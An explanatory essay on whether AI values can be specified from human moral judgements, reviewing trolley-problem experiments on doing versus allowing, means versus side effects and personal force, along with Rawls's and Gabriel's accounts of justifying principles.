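# Learning moral principles from human judgements to specify an AI's values

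## What does it mean for moral judgements to track a principle?

Anyone who builds an AI system to act on people's behalf has to specify what counts as acting well. This is hard to do by hand, because people recognise right and wrong in far more situations than they can write rules for. One proposal is to learn the specification from moral judgements. Researchers present people with cases, record their verdicts, look for regularities and use these to describe what the system should value. The idea draws on experimental psychology, machine learning and moral philosophy, as moral philosophers have long used verdicts on imagined cases as evidence.

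### Switch and Footbridge

Most of this work uses two cases about a runaway trolley. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem to modern ethics in 1967, and Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *Reviving Rawls’s Linguistic Analogy*, later put versions of it to online volunteers. In Switch, Denise is a passenger on a trolley whose brakes have failed and whose driver has fainted. Five people on the track ahead cannot get off in time. Denise can turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Footbridge, Frank stands on a bridge over the track, and the only thing within reach heavy enough to stop the trolley is a large man wearing a backpack. Frank can shove the man into its path, which will kill him and save the five.

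In both cases, one person dies if the agent acts and five die otherwise. Yet in an initial data set of some 5,000 people, most of them from English-speaking countries, 89% judged Denise's act permissible and 11% judged Frank's permissible. The gap was statistically significant in every national, religious, age and educational group large enough to test, except the Irish sample of 16 people, where it fell just short. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, later collected responses from 70,000 people to three such dilemmas, including Switch and Footbridge. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, although acceptance of each one varied a good deal between countries.

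A moral judgement here is a person's verdict on a case, such as "permissible" or a rating on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. People judge the two trolley cases differently even though the number of deaths is the same, and several other differences could explain why. In Switch, the death is a side effect that Denise foresees but does not need, since her plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. In Footbridge, the man is the means, since Frank's plan fails unless the trolley hits him. Frank also uses his hands, and he exposes the man to a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Because the cases differ in all these respects at once, we cannot tell from the gap between 89% and 11% alone which of them people respond to.

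In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) use "principle" for a single factor that consistently produces different judgements when an experimenter varies it and holds the rest of the dilemma constant. A tracked principle is a principle in this sense. The definition concerns differences between cases, so a person who thinks both Denise and Frank did wrong can still track a principle by rating one of them worse. Cushman and colleagues also make no assumption about the psychological mechanism, so a factor counts as a principle whether it works through a rule that people consciously apply, a flash of alarm or habit.

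People don't have to be able to say what the factor is, either. A stated principle is the rule that someone gives when asked to justify a judgement, and it may differ from the principle that their judgements track. Hauser and colleagues asked people who had judged Denise and Frank differently to explain why. An answer passed if it named any factual difference between the two cases and claimed that difference as the basis of the judgement. Even by this lenient standard, only 30% of people passed. Some of the rest reported a gut feeling. Others appealed to saving the greater number in one case and to the wrongness of killing in the other, without reconciling the two. Hauser and colleagues compare this to a baseball fielder, who runs to the right spot to catch a fly ball but can't state the principles he uses to get there.

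One answer that passed was that pushing a man is personal or emotionally salient and flipping a switch is not. Emotional salience is how strongly a case, or its description, arouses feeling, for instance through vividness or closeness. If it accounts for part of the gap between Switch and Footbridge, it is a confound for anyone measuring the weight of the means/side-effect distinction. A confound is an influence on judgements that is mixed with the principle of interest and that, on reflection, should not count. Whether an influence is mixed with the principle is a statistical question, but the claim that it should not count is a moral one and needs an argument.

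The training target is whatever developers optimise an AI to match or satisfy. It can be a set of verdicts, a list of principles or a procedure for reaching verdicts. If the target is the raw verdicts on Switch and Footbridge, a system that fits them well will reproduce the whole gap between them, including any part that comes from the vividness of the shove.

### Following, accepting and being correct

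Statements that "people believe P" tend to conflate three claims about a principle P: that people's judgements follow it, that people accept it on reflection, and that it is correct. One example of such a principle is that harming someone through physical contact is worse than doing the same harm without contact.

People's judgements can follow a principle that they don't accept. When Cushman and colleagues used matched scenarios to test the principle that harm by physical contact is worse than harm without it, people rated harm by contact as less permissible, yet many of them would not defend the distinction afterwards. One participant, looking back at a pair of scenarios in which one man pulled a line and another pushed, wrote that the view "is hard to justify now".

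A person can also accept a principle that her judgements do not follow. Suppose this participant goes on to adopt the opposite principle, that contact makes no moral difference. She may hold it sincerely and still penalise the push in her next set of ratings, just as people who try to shed a prejudice often find that it still affects their judgements.

Whether a principle is correct doesn't depend on whether people judge by it or endorse it. If contact did matter morally, for some reason nobody had yet noticed, the principle would be correct even in a population that gave contact no weight and rejected the distinction when asked. Conversely, many people in slave-holding societies judged by a principle of racial rank and endorsed it when challenged, but they were wrong.

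Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Controlled experiments can establish the first. The second requires reflective endorsement, which means that a person sees what a principle implies and why she was inclined to follow it, and still accepts it. Only moral argument can support the third, though the first two claims may serve as premises in that argument. Even after experiments have established the first claim, the proposal to specify an AI's values from human judgements still depends on the other two, and much of the disagreement about the proposal concerns whether they can be established.

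### Rawls's decision procedure

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the classic account of how to get from moral judgements to principles. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. He modelled his method on inductive logic, where philosophers of science study how sensible people weigh evidence, extract the criteria and then test those criteria on harder problems. Rawls proposed to do the same for ethics by collecting the considered judgements of competent judges and then looking for principles that account for them.

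Rawls's competent judge has four characteristics. She has at least normal intelligence. She knows the facts of the case and what an average person can be expected to know about the world. She is reasonable, meaning she looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to reconsider, and tries to know and allow for her own emotional and moral leanings. She also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, from experience or imagination, so she can appraise each as carefully as if it were her own. Rawls deliberately left the principles a judge holds out of this definition. He wanted to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it, which would be circular if applying it were what made them competent.

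Even competent judges have bad days, so Rawls put seven further conditions on the judgements:

- The judge will not suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- She does not stand to gain personally from the decision.
- The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one and not an especially hard one.
- She has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak.
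- She feels certain of the judgement.
- The judgement is stable: competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
- It is intuitive, in the sense that she did not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles. (Testing a principle against judgements that the principle itself produced would prove nothing.)

The third condition rules out all hypothetical cases, including Switch, Footbridge and nearly everything else in the experimental literature. Rawls wanted verdicts on problems that people know and have had a chance to think about. Hauser and colleagues instead defend artificial dilemmas, because real controversies such as euthanasia and abortion come with entrenched beliefs and emotional biases, and an invented case can keep the structure of the problem without them. It also lets an experimenter change one detail at a time. Invented cases are therefore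 better for finding out what people's judgements follow, but they give weaker evidence that those judgements deserve any authority.

After collecting the judgements, the next task is to find what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles such that a competent person who applied them consciously and consistently to the same cases would reach the same verdicts. The principles must be general, intelligible to an ordinary person and as few as possible, since nothing is gained by having a separate principle for every case. Rawls insisted that an explication is not a theory of what causes the judgements. It would be equally satisfactory whether they came from moral insight or from emotional attitudes with a social history.

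An explication is therefore different from a tracked principle, as the trolley cases show. "Do not use a person's death as a means" and "do not kill with your hands" both fit the majority verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. Both rules would be satisfactory explications for that pair of cases, even if people respond to only one of the two features. A wider range of cases would distinguish the rules, and Rawls wanted a range as wide as everyday moral life. A developer who fits rules to a limited set of verdicts can't be sure that the set includes the cases needed to distinguish them.

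Fitting the judgements was only the first of four tests that Rawls set for a justifiable principle. The second is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after free criticism and open discussion. The third is whether it can settle new cases, and cases on which people currently disagree, in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable; his example was the long dispute over punishment. The fourth is whether people keep the principle and correct their judgements when the two conflict. For example, people often blame others for traits that those others could not have chosen to avoid. Rawls observed that when people are confronted with the rule that nobody deserves condemnation for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. He thought it desirable, though not essential, to explain the discarded judgement, for instance by a factual mistake or a narrow bias.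 This kind of correction was an early form of the mutual adjustment between principles and judgements that he later called reflective equilibrium.

Rawls expected the procedure to yield satisfactory explications only of limited areas, and thought that ethics would have to proceed piece by piece. His sample principles concern the justice of competing claims. One is that nobody may deny a claim unless satisfying it would foreseeably interfere with another claim. Rawls applied this to the Inquisition, which defended itself on the ground that heretical teaching damned souls. He replied that no acceptable evidence supported that belief, so the Inquisition had not shown any interference.

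### Why a designer might want principles

The main argument against the simpler approach of training a system on verdicts alone is that no set of verdicts covers every case. Actions combine into an unlimited variety of events, and, as Hauser and colleagues note, a theory that attached a separate judgement to each would be burdensome and incomplete. Remembering that it was wrong for John to attack Fred is not enough to judge other cases. People need a principle with variables for the agent, intention, action, victim and consequence, which they can apply to people and acts they have never encountered. An AI system will also encounter many cases that no annotator has labelled, and its behaviour there depends on what it has generalised from the labelled ones.

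Explicit principles also make a system easier to inspect and correct. A considered judgement, as Rawls described it, is a verdict that one interest should come before others given the facts, without any reasons. A reviewer with a set of such judgements can check whether a system reproduces them. She cannot tell from them why it does so, or what it will do in a case with only one of two considerations that always appeared together in the set. If people decide on reflection that physical contact should not matter, a designer who works with explicit principles can remove it from the list, whereas one who works with verdicts would have to find and relabel every verdict it had influenced.

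Verdicts are still needed. If only 30% of people can name any relevant difference between Switch and Footbridge, then a list compiled by asking people for their principles will miss much of what guides their judgement. Someone or something also has to apply the principles. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites findings that in a substantial share of preference-labelling data the principles either conflict or favour neither option. In such cases, the decision depends on how the system interprets the list.

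### True principles and fair ones

Even if the method yields a clear set of principles, a developer would still need some justification for building them into a system that other people have to live with. The most widely discussed account of what could justify this comes from Gabriel (2020), then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. Gabriel compares six things developers might align an AI with and finds the first five insufficient on their own.

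| Target of alignment | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|
| Instructions | A literal reading can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas got the golden touch he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | People can intend harmful, irrational or misinformed things |
| Revealed preferences (what behaviour shows people to prefer) | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people who have adapted to deprivation may want too little |
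| Informed preferences | A rational and well-informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests or well-being | An act can serve someone's interest and still be wrong, as theft can |
| Values (what the agent morally ought to do) | Leaves open which values, and who chooses them |

He settles on the last, in the form of principles that let people direct an AI within moral limits. He also denies that these principles can be derived from data alone, because people may be mistaken in what they do and in what they believe. Someone must still decide whose behaviour to include in the data, and whether, for instance, to leave out people who are clearly unethical.

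Gabriel thinks the task is not to find the true moral theory and implement it, for two reasons. First, every leading candidate in Western philosophy either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undetermined. Second, even a developer who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people differ about value. Building the theory into a powerful technology anyway would impose it on people who disagree, which Gabriel regards as a route to domination.

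Gabriel therefore replaces the search for true principles with a search for fair ones, which people with different moral beliefs can each endorse on reflection. Their reasons can differ. One person may support human rights because life is sacred and another because rights reduce suffering. Rawls, in his later work, called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel sees three ways to look for such principles: find existing agreement, with human rights as the leading candidate; ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society; or let people decide by discussion and vote.

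Of the three claims about a principle, this relies mainly on acceptance, and it requires acceptance by people who disagree about much else. Experiments on moral judgement provide only indirect evidence of that. The common ranking that Awad and colleagues found in 42 countries is encouraging for those who hope for shared principles, but it shows agreement in verdicts rather than principles, and only about their order. Two countries can both rank Footbridge below Switch and still differ over whether Denise may turn the trolley. Endorsement also has a weakness as a standard, since a whole generation can endorse something unjust. Gabriel acknowledges this and says that any process for choosing principles should be able to cope with widespread moral error and avoid tying AI too closely to present morality.

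## How do experiments find out which features a judgement responds to?

People can endorse or reject a principle only after someone has identified it, but comparing Switch with Footbridge leaves too many candidate principles. Experimenters narrow them down with minimal pairs, which are pairs of scenarios that differ in only one feature. If people rate the two scenarios differently, that feature must be responsible. Psychologists took this method from moral philosophy and added samples, rating scales and significance tests.

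### Evan, Jeff, Frank and Dennis

Cushman and colleagues used minimal pairs to test three principles. The action principle holds that causing harm by acting is worse than causing it by failing to act. The intention principle holds that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect. The contact principle, which many participants later declined to defend, holds that causing harm through physical contact is worse than causing it without contact.

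Visitors to a research website read 32 scenarios and rated each protagonist's conduct from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Thirty of the scenarios formed 18 minimal pairs, six for each principle, with some scenarios used in more than one pair. The other two were controls, in which five people died although the protagonist could have avoided this without any sacrifice. The researchers excluded anyone who judged that conduct permissible or who spent less than four seconds on any scenario, which left 332 people.

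Four of the scenarios concern a boxcar rolling towards five people:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of the boxcar. The man's body slows it, and the five survive.
- Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling. He leaves it alone, and the man falls and slows the boxcar.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, which is enough to save the five. The same lever also drops a man onto the side track, where the boxcar hits him.

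Each of the other three scenarios forms a pair with Evan's.

| Pair | Feature that differs | Judged worse | Mean difference in rating | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan and Jeff | Acting or failing to act | Evan | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Evan and Dennis | Means or side effect | Evan | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Evan and Frank | Contact or no contact | Frank | 1.07 | 0.62 |

The effect size d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, so it measures the average difference relative to how much the difference varies from person to person. For Evan and Jeff, d is 0.70 divided by 2.03.

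In 17 of the 18 pairs, the difference was statistically significant and in the direction the principle predicts. The exception was a contact pair involving rubble, where the difference was also in the predicted direction but small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14). By Cushman and colleagues' definition, people therefore track all three principles, at least on average and in cases of life and death.

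### What people say when asked why

Cushman and colleagues then asked the same participants to justify their ratings on up to five pairs each, using only pairs they had rated in line with the principle. Participants saw the two texts side by side, with a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible, and explained the difference. Coders counted an explanation as sufficient by much the same lenient standard that Hauser and colleagues applied to Denise and Frank.

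People gave a sufficient reason in 81% of cases for action pairs, 60% for contact pairs and 32% for intention pairs. The coders would have accepted any difference that fitted the ratings, but 95% of the sufficient reasons relied on the principle under test.

The remaining answers to the intention pairs were a mixture. In 22% of cases people said they were unsure how to justify their ratings or couldn't do it, and in 17% they denied that there was any moral difference. In another 16% they offered a principle that didn't fit their own ratings, though the coders agreed poorly about which answers belonged in this group. And in 29% they either said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or appealed to facts that weren't in the story. (The categories overlap.)

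Some of those mistakes may have been real, but real mistakes should be equally common whichever principle a pair tests. Cushman and colleagues found that people gave mistakes or invented facts as explanations for 5% of all the action pairs they had judged and 9% of each of the other two kinds. This difference suggests that people made up some of these explanations on the spot because they had no better one. The differences between principles remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the gap in ratings, so smaller gaps don't fully explain why the intention pairs were harder to justify.

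If a developer only asked people for their principles, the answers would cover acting and failing to act much better than means and side effects. The figure of 32% is probably higher than the developer would get, since these participants had both stories in front of them and knew which they had favoured. The answers might also leave out contact, because although people could usually name it, in 13% of cases they denied that it made a moral difference, and few people volunteer a principle that they wouldn't defend.

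A sufficient reason doesn't prove that the person judged by it, even if it matches the principle their judgements follow. Someone who writes that Evan acted and Jeff did not may have noticed this only when comparing the texts afterwards. Cushman and colleagues therefore regard their method as better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

### Crossing several features

Besides touching the man, Frank stands right behind him and moves him with his own muscles, whereas Evan uses a lever and gravity moves the man. So a pair of scenarios meant to vary only contact also varies other features. To separate features that usually occur together, experimenters use factorial designs, in which they write a scenario for each combination of the features.

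Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, did this for contact, closeness and what they call personal force. Personal force is force that an agent's own muscles apply to the victim, as in a push with the hands or with a pole. Shooting someone doesn't count, because the explosion supplies the force. The researchers approached people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one version of Footbridge to rate on a nine-point scale of acceptability. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, reprints the average ratings:

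| How the man ends up on the track | Close | Contact | Personal force | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Joe pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 4.15 |
| Joe opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | Yes | No | No | 5.14 |
| Joe opens the trapdoor with a remote switch | No | No | No | 5.02 |

Each row differs from the next in one feature. Only the step from the pole to the nearby switch, which removes personal force, changed ratings significantly (d = 0.40). This is only weak evidence that physical contact has no effect, because a non-significant result is compatible with a small effect, and pushing by hand did score slightly lower than using the pole. But Greene and colleagues found the same pattern in a different story, in which someone must leave an overloaded speedboat so that five swimmers can be saved. On the seven-point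 scale, 91 people rated pushing the passenger out by hand 2.28 on average, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.3.

In all of these cases the harm is a means. To see whether personal force also matters when the harm is a side effect, Greene and colleagues varied the two features independently in an experiment with 366 people. In one scenario, Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach the switch that will save the five, and he knocks a man to his death on the way. This involves personal force, but the collision is a side effect. In another, Joe must push the man aside to get to the switch. In two more scenarios, the trolley is diverted onto a loop of track, without personal force. A man's body stops the trolley in one, and a heavy weight behind him stops it in the other.

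The deliberate push averaged 4.98 on the nine-point scale, and the other three scenarios scored between 5.85 and 6.25, with no significant differences among them. Personal force and the means/side-effect distinction thus interacted, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Greene and colleagues then went back to the 2006 data and sorted the 19 scenarios about actions into the same four groups. The average ratings, on the seven-point scale, were:

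| | No personal force | Personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | 3.58 | 2.92 |
| Harm as a side effect | 4.25 | 4.53 |

Personal force lowered the average by 0.66 points when the harm was a means, but raised it by a non-significant 0.28 when the harm was a side effect. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.94 points. It would have been zero if the effects of the two features had simply added together.

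The gap of 1.07 between Evan and Frank is therefore probably due mostly to personal force, rather than to contact as it first appeared. The gap also can't be treated as a fixed penalty for personal force, because both men use the victim as a means, and the penalty may disappear when the harm is a side effect. A system that learned from this pair to subtract one point for pushing would misjudge the man who collides with someone while running to a switch.

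Two things make the second correction less certain. In the 2006 data, one contact pair, labelled "foreseen burning", appears to involve a side effect, yet people still rated the version with contact 0.37 points lower. That drop is bigger than the 0.24 in the "intended burning" pair. The regrouped averages also compare different stories, so they are less tightly controlled than minimal pairs.

The deliberate push is also an odd example of harm as a means, because Joe needs the man out of the way but doesn't need him to die. Greene and colleagues acknowledge this and add that one could say the same about Footbridge, where the agent needs the man's body to stop the trolley and his death is, strictly speaking, a further consequence. Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect depends on how finely we divide up the agent's plan. The experiment relies on one way of dividing it, and any system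 that learned from the experiment would too.

Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, object to the notion of personal force itself. They think researchers kept redefining "personal" harm to preserve their original interpretation, which makes the account circular. They would instead ask whether the agent has to carry out the harm herself or merely starts a process that then runs on its own. The results for the pole and the oar partly answer the charge of circularity, since predictions based on the definition of personal force could have failed there. But Christensen and colleagues' definition would seem to classify the hand, the pole and the trapdoor just as the personal force definition does, so results from these cases can't show which definition is better.

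### Averages, individuals and stories

An average difference may describe few of the people behind it. For Evan and Jeff, the mean difference was 0.70 and the standard deviation was 2.03. Two ratings on this scale can differ by at most six points, so if nobody had rated Jeff's omission as worse than Evan's act, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1.9. Some people must therefore have rated the omission as worse. Defenders can reply that a single pair of ratings is noisy, and that inattention increases the spread along with real disagreement. Every participant also rated six pairs for each principle, which is enough to estimate roughly which features each person responds to. The limitation comes from averaging over people, and a different analysis of the same ratings could reduce it.

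Adding participants doesn't make up for using too few stories, because effects can vary widely between stories that test the same principle. In the 2006 study, the action principle had an effect size of 0.84 in a story about a pond and 0.13 in one about a switch, and effect sizes for the intention principle ranged from 0.15 to 0.70. Anyone who had tested only the pond story would have greatly overestimated how much acting matters. The psychologist Bence Bago led a test of personal force with 7,744 participants before exclusions, but it used only two stories, the trolley and the speedboat. In the regrouped 2006 data, only three scenarios combined personal force with harm as a means.

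Defenders can say that the effect went in the same direction in all 18 pairs, though its size varied. When Greene and colleagues regrouped the data, they also treated each scenario, rather than each participant, as one observation, which tests whether a result would carry over to new stories. The evidence is therefore much better for the claim that a feature matters than for any particular estimate of how much it matters.

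### Features that change together

Even carefully written pairs of stories can differ in more ways than intended. Dennis and Evan are supposed to differ only in whether the man's fall is a side effect or a means, but Dennis's lever also diverts the boxcar and Evan's doesn't. This is hard to avoid, because to turn a means into a side effect, the writer has to give the agent another way to save the five, which changes the causal structure of the story. Experimenters can use several stories, so that the unwanted differences vary from story to story. If the effect shows up with a boxcar, a speedboat and a fire, an accidental feature of one of them is unlikely to explain it.

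A dilemma's wording can also vary along with the feature being tested. Earlier studies had found that people object more to the loop case in which the man's body stops the trolley than to the one in which the weight does. Greene and colleagues found no difference, and they attribute the earlier result to texts that described the victim as a "heavy object" only in the first case. Christensen and colleagues found many such problems in the sets of dilemmas that neuroscientists had been using for years. In one dilemma, the agent can avert a nuclear accident by pushing a plant foreman into the fuel rods, but the story first hints that the plant was unsafe, so readers may feel that the foreman deserves it. Some questions used the word "kill" and others "save". The team rewrote 46 dilemmas to reduce such differences, and in their Spanish version judgements still depended on personal force, whether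 the harm was intended, whether the agent benefited and whether the victim would have died anyway.

The philosopher Peter Railton asked his ethics students about two hand gestures that would save five workers from a trolley. In the first case, waving to the workers gets them to step out of the trolley's path, but another man will misread the wave and step in front of the trolley. Waving was approved by 87% of the students, but only 42% approved of beckoning a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley. Railton's explanation was that beckoning betrays trust. But the man who misreads the wave also dies as a side effect, while the man who is beckoned dies as a means of stopping the trolley. Comparing these two cases can't show which difference the students were responding to, but a factorial design can, because it varies the two features independently.

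In *To beckon or not to beckon*, McHugh, Francis and colleagues (2024) added the two missing versions, a wave that kills as a means and a beckoning that kills as a side effect, and gave all four to 305 students. The gesture made no difference to whether students would act. An equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter, excluded a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Whether the death was a means or a side effect made a large difference. Since neither gesture involves personal force, this is also evidence against the idea that the means/side-effect distinction matters only in combination with personal force. However, McHugh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small average effect that depends on personal force.

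In almost every case so far, saving more people also requires the agent to act. A person who refuses may care little about numbers or may just be reluctant to act. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) separated these explanations by adding a second version of each dilemma, in which a friend is about to press the lever and the participant can stop him, so doing nothing saves more people. Students who had to memorise a complicated pattern of dots chose to save the greater number more often than students with an easy pattern, but only in the version that required them to act. With the standard dilemmas alone, the memory task would have seemed to make people care more about numbers in general. The new version isn't a clean comparison either, because letting a friend act raises its own questions about who is responsible.

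### Readers who don't believe the story

Experimenters can't control what readers assume about a case. Someone told that a man's body will certainly stop a trolley may doubt it and judge the push as a likely waste of a life. She is then judging a different case from the one the experimenter intended, so her low rating is little evidence about the effect of means or personal force. Greene and colleagues asked people to suspend disbelief and excluded 31 who reported that they couldn't or wouldn't. Afterwards, they asked the rest how likely it was that the plan would really turn out as described, better or worse. People who expected a worse result rated the action as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers controlled for these expectations. This answers the objection well but not completely, because people may have adjusted their expectations to fit a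 verdict they had already given.

A related complaint is that the cases are too strange to reveal much about ordinary morality. Christensen and colleagues concede some of this. They threw out a dilemma about a cliffhanger because it required unlikely acrobatics, and removed assurances that nobody would find out what the agent had done. But they kept only dilemmas about killing, because they worried that a lie or a theft might seem less serious alongside a killing. The resulting set is more uniform but covers less of moral life.

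Defenders of strange cases can cite Hauser and colleagues' argument from control, and they can also point to less dramatic examples. Greene cites studies in which people objected less to damaging property, reordering a waiting list for medical treatment or unfairly raising the price of a cancer drug when the harm was indirect and a side effect. Those findings make it unlikely that the pattern exists only in trolley problems. They don't establish how large it is in everyday decisions, which a developer would also need to know.

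### Judging an act and choosing it

Most of these studies ask whether an act is acceptable, but some ask what the participant would do, and the answers can differ. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) asked 240 students both questions after each dilemma. On average, the students called the sacrifice acceptable 43% of the time and said they would carry it out 51% of the time, so some must have chosen acts they had just judged unacceptable.

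The victim's identity also affected the two answers differently. With each step from close relative to stranger, the odds of accepting the sacrifice rose by a factor of about 1.17 for judgements and 1.49 for choices. People were more willing to carry out the sacrifice than to approve of it when the victim was a stranger, and less willing when the victim was a close relative. A feature can therefore have different weights in what people approve of and in what they say they would do. Both answers were hypothetical, but Tassy and colleagues also cite an experiment with real dilemmas in which participants inflicted more pain on someone than they judged acceptable.

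Defenders of judgement data can accept all this. People often do what they believe is wrong, especially when their family is involved, and this isn't usually a reason to revise the belief. If the aim is to learn what people consider permissible, the right question is whether an act is acceptable, and predicting behaviour is a separate task. Combining answers to "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" in one data set creates a practical problem, because the victim's closeness has a different weight in each. A model fitted to the combined data would learn a blend of what people approve of and what they would do themselves.

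## Which principles do people's judgements track?

Experimenters have concentrated on six features: whether the agent does harm or allows it, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses bodily force ("personal force"), how many people the act saves, whether the victim would have died anyway, and who benefits. The evidence on them is very uneven. Data on personal force come from 45 countries, whereas the figures below on who benefits come from 43 Spanish-speaking students.

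### Doing and allowing

In the 2006 experiment with Evan and Jeff, people rated harmful acts as worse than matching omissions in all six stories. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared those 332 English-speaking participants with 327 Russians who rated the same scenarios in translation. The Russians showed a reliable difference in only four of the six stories. Their difference was as large as the English speakers' for the story about a pond (d of about 0.8) and close to zero for one about a switch.

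The two samples differed on a third story, about a ship. Western men rated the act 0.66 points lower than the omission and Western women 1.06 points lower, but the gap was 0.33 for Russian men and 0.03 for Russian women. Although the Russian women's average gap was near zero, the standard deviation of their differences was 2.75 points, so many of them must have rated the act and the omission far apart, some in one direction and some in the other.

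The clearest exception is a rural Mayan community where, as Arutyunova and colleagues recount, people judged harmful acts and omissions about equally bad, but judged harm as a means worse than harm as a side effect. Educated Mayans living in towns showed the Western pattern. We can't tell from one community whether the exception is peculiar to Mayan culture or typical of small-scale societies, but it counts against calling the action principle universal.

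All these stories are about killing. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) tested whether the principle extends to other offences. They asked 151 American undergraduates to rate the wrongness of 12 offences, including theft, littering, flag-burning and cannibalism, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each offence came in two versions. In one pair, Alex pays a masseuse an extra $20 for oral sex, while Aaron gives her a $20 tip and doesn't stop her when she begins. For each offence, the researchers excluded anyone who rated both versions zero, because they wanted to know how people judge omissions when they consider the behaviour wrong at all.

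The students rated the omission as less wrong for all 12 offences, though for marijuana use the difference was only marginally significant. Converted to the effect size used in the 2006 study, the differences range from about 0.16 for marijuana to 0.78 for injuring someone, a range close to that for killing. But the effect disappeared for four of the offences among students who had rated the acts first. The pairs are also less closely matched than the trolley pairs. Alex sets out to buy sex and Aaron doesn't, so people may be responding to what each man intended rather than to whether he acted.

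### Means and side effects

The cleanest test of the means/side-effect distinction is the looping track, where the trolley is stopped either by a man's body (the means version) or by a heavy object behind him (the side-effect version). The agent throws a switch in both, so physical contact can't explain a difference. The legal scholar John Mikhail found that 62% of people permitted the side-effect version and 48% the means version. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) reports 72% and 56%. But two later studies found no difference, with 89% permitting each version in one study and 77% in the other.

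In *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, Feltz and May (2017) combined 101 published and unpublished studies, with 24,058 participants, to test whether people judge harm used as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. They ran three separate analyses because the studies used different designs. The well-known standardised mean difference of 0.87 comes only from the 40 studies where different people rated each case, and it means that the average ratings were 0.87 standard deviations apart. In the 31 studies where the same people rated both cases, the difference was 0.57. The other 30 studies asked people to choose between categories such as "permissible" and "impermissible", and the odds of accepting the harm were about five times higher when it was a side effect.

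The main finding is that judgements of means and side-effect cases differ less when physical contact does not also vary between the cases. In most of the studies, the agent touches the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case, as in comparisons of Footbridge with Switch. The difference was 0.99 in these studies and 0.41 in those where contact did not vary with the means. Among studies in which the same people rated both cases, the corresponding figures were 0.71 and 0.24.

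This helps to explain why Feltz and May call the overall difference small in their abstract, although 0.87 is large by the usual convention and they call it "medium to large" in their discussion. "Small" does fit the effect that remains without contact, which is the better measure of the principle itself. They think this effect is real, and its direction is the same in all three analyses. But the evidence is not overwhelming, since the 95% confidence interval for the 0.41 figure runs from 0.02 to 0.80 and only just excludes zero.

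The meta-analysis can't establish that contact makes people more sensitive to whether a harm is a means, because in the studies with contact the harm becomes a means and the agent also touches the victim. The combined difference would exceed 0.41 even if people objected to each feature separately and their objections were simply additive. Only a factorial design, such as the one Greene and colleagues used for the push and the looping track, can distinguish these possibilities.

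Feltz and May leave several interpretations open. A sceptic could dismiss the small remaining effect as an error in how people apply their principles, though Feltz and May think this unlikely because the effect also appears in cases without violence. Contact might instead help people notice that the victim is being used as a means. They compare this to having one's eyes open, which lets a person see that an object is red but is not part of the reason for calling it red. On this interpretation, contact would have no moral weight of its own, and a developer would be wrong to record it as a principle. Or people may respond mainly to the two features together, in which case neither should go on a list of principles by itself.

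The estimates also vary widely around these averages. In the first group of studies, they ranged from -0.87, where people rated the side effect as worse, to 2.52, and over 90% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Some of the variation may come from differences between people. Feltz and May point out that we would see an average of about 0.5 if half the population drew the distinction strongly and the other half didn't draw it at all.

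In the groups tested so far, the means/side-effect distinction has held more consistently than the action principle. The Russians rated harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect in all six stories, although in one story the difference among men was too small to be reliable. Hauser and colleagues also found the looping-track effect in all 16 religious, educational, age and gender groups that were large enough to test. Their sample for this pair of scenarios was too heavily American and white to compare countries or ethnic groups.

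Hauser and colleagues also concluded that exposure to moral philosophy made no difference to how far people used the distinction, but their test had little chance of detecting a difference. It relied on people who had judged both looping-track cases in one session, and only 5.8% of them gave different verdicts on the two. In the raw figures, the gap between the cases was 25 percentage points among people who had read some moral philosophy and 13 among everyone else, which suggests that exposure did make a difference.

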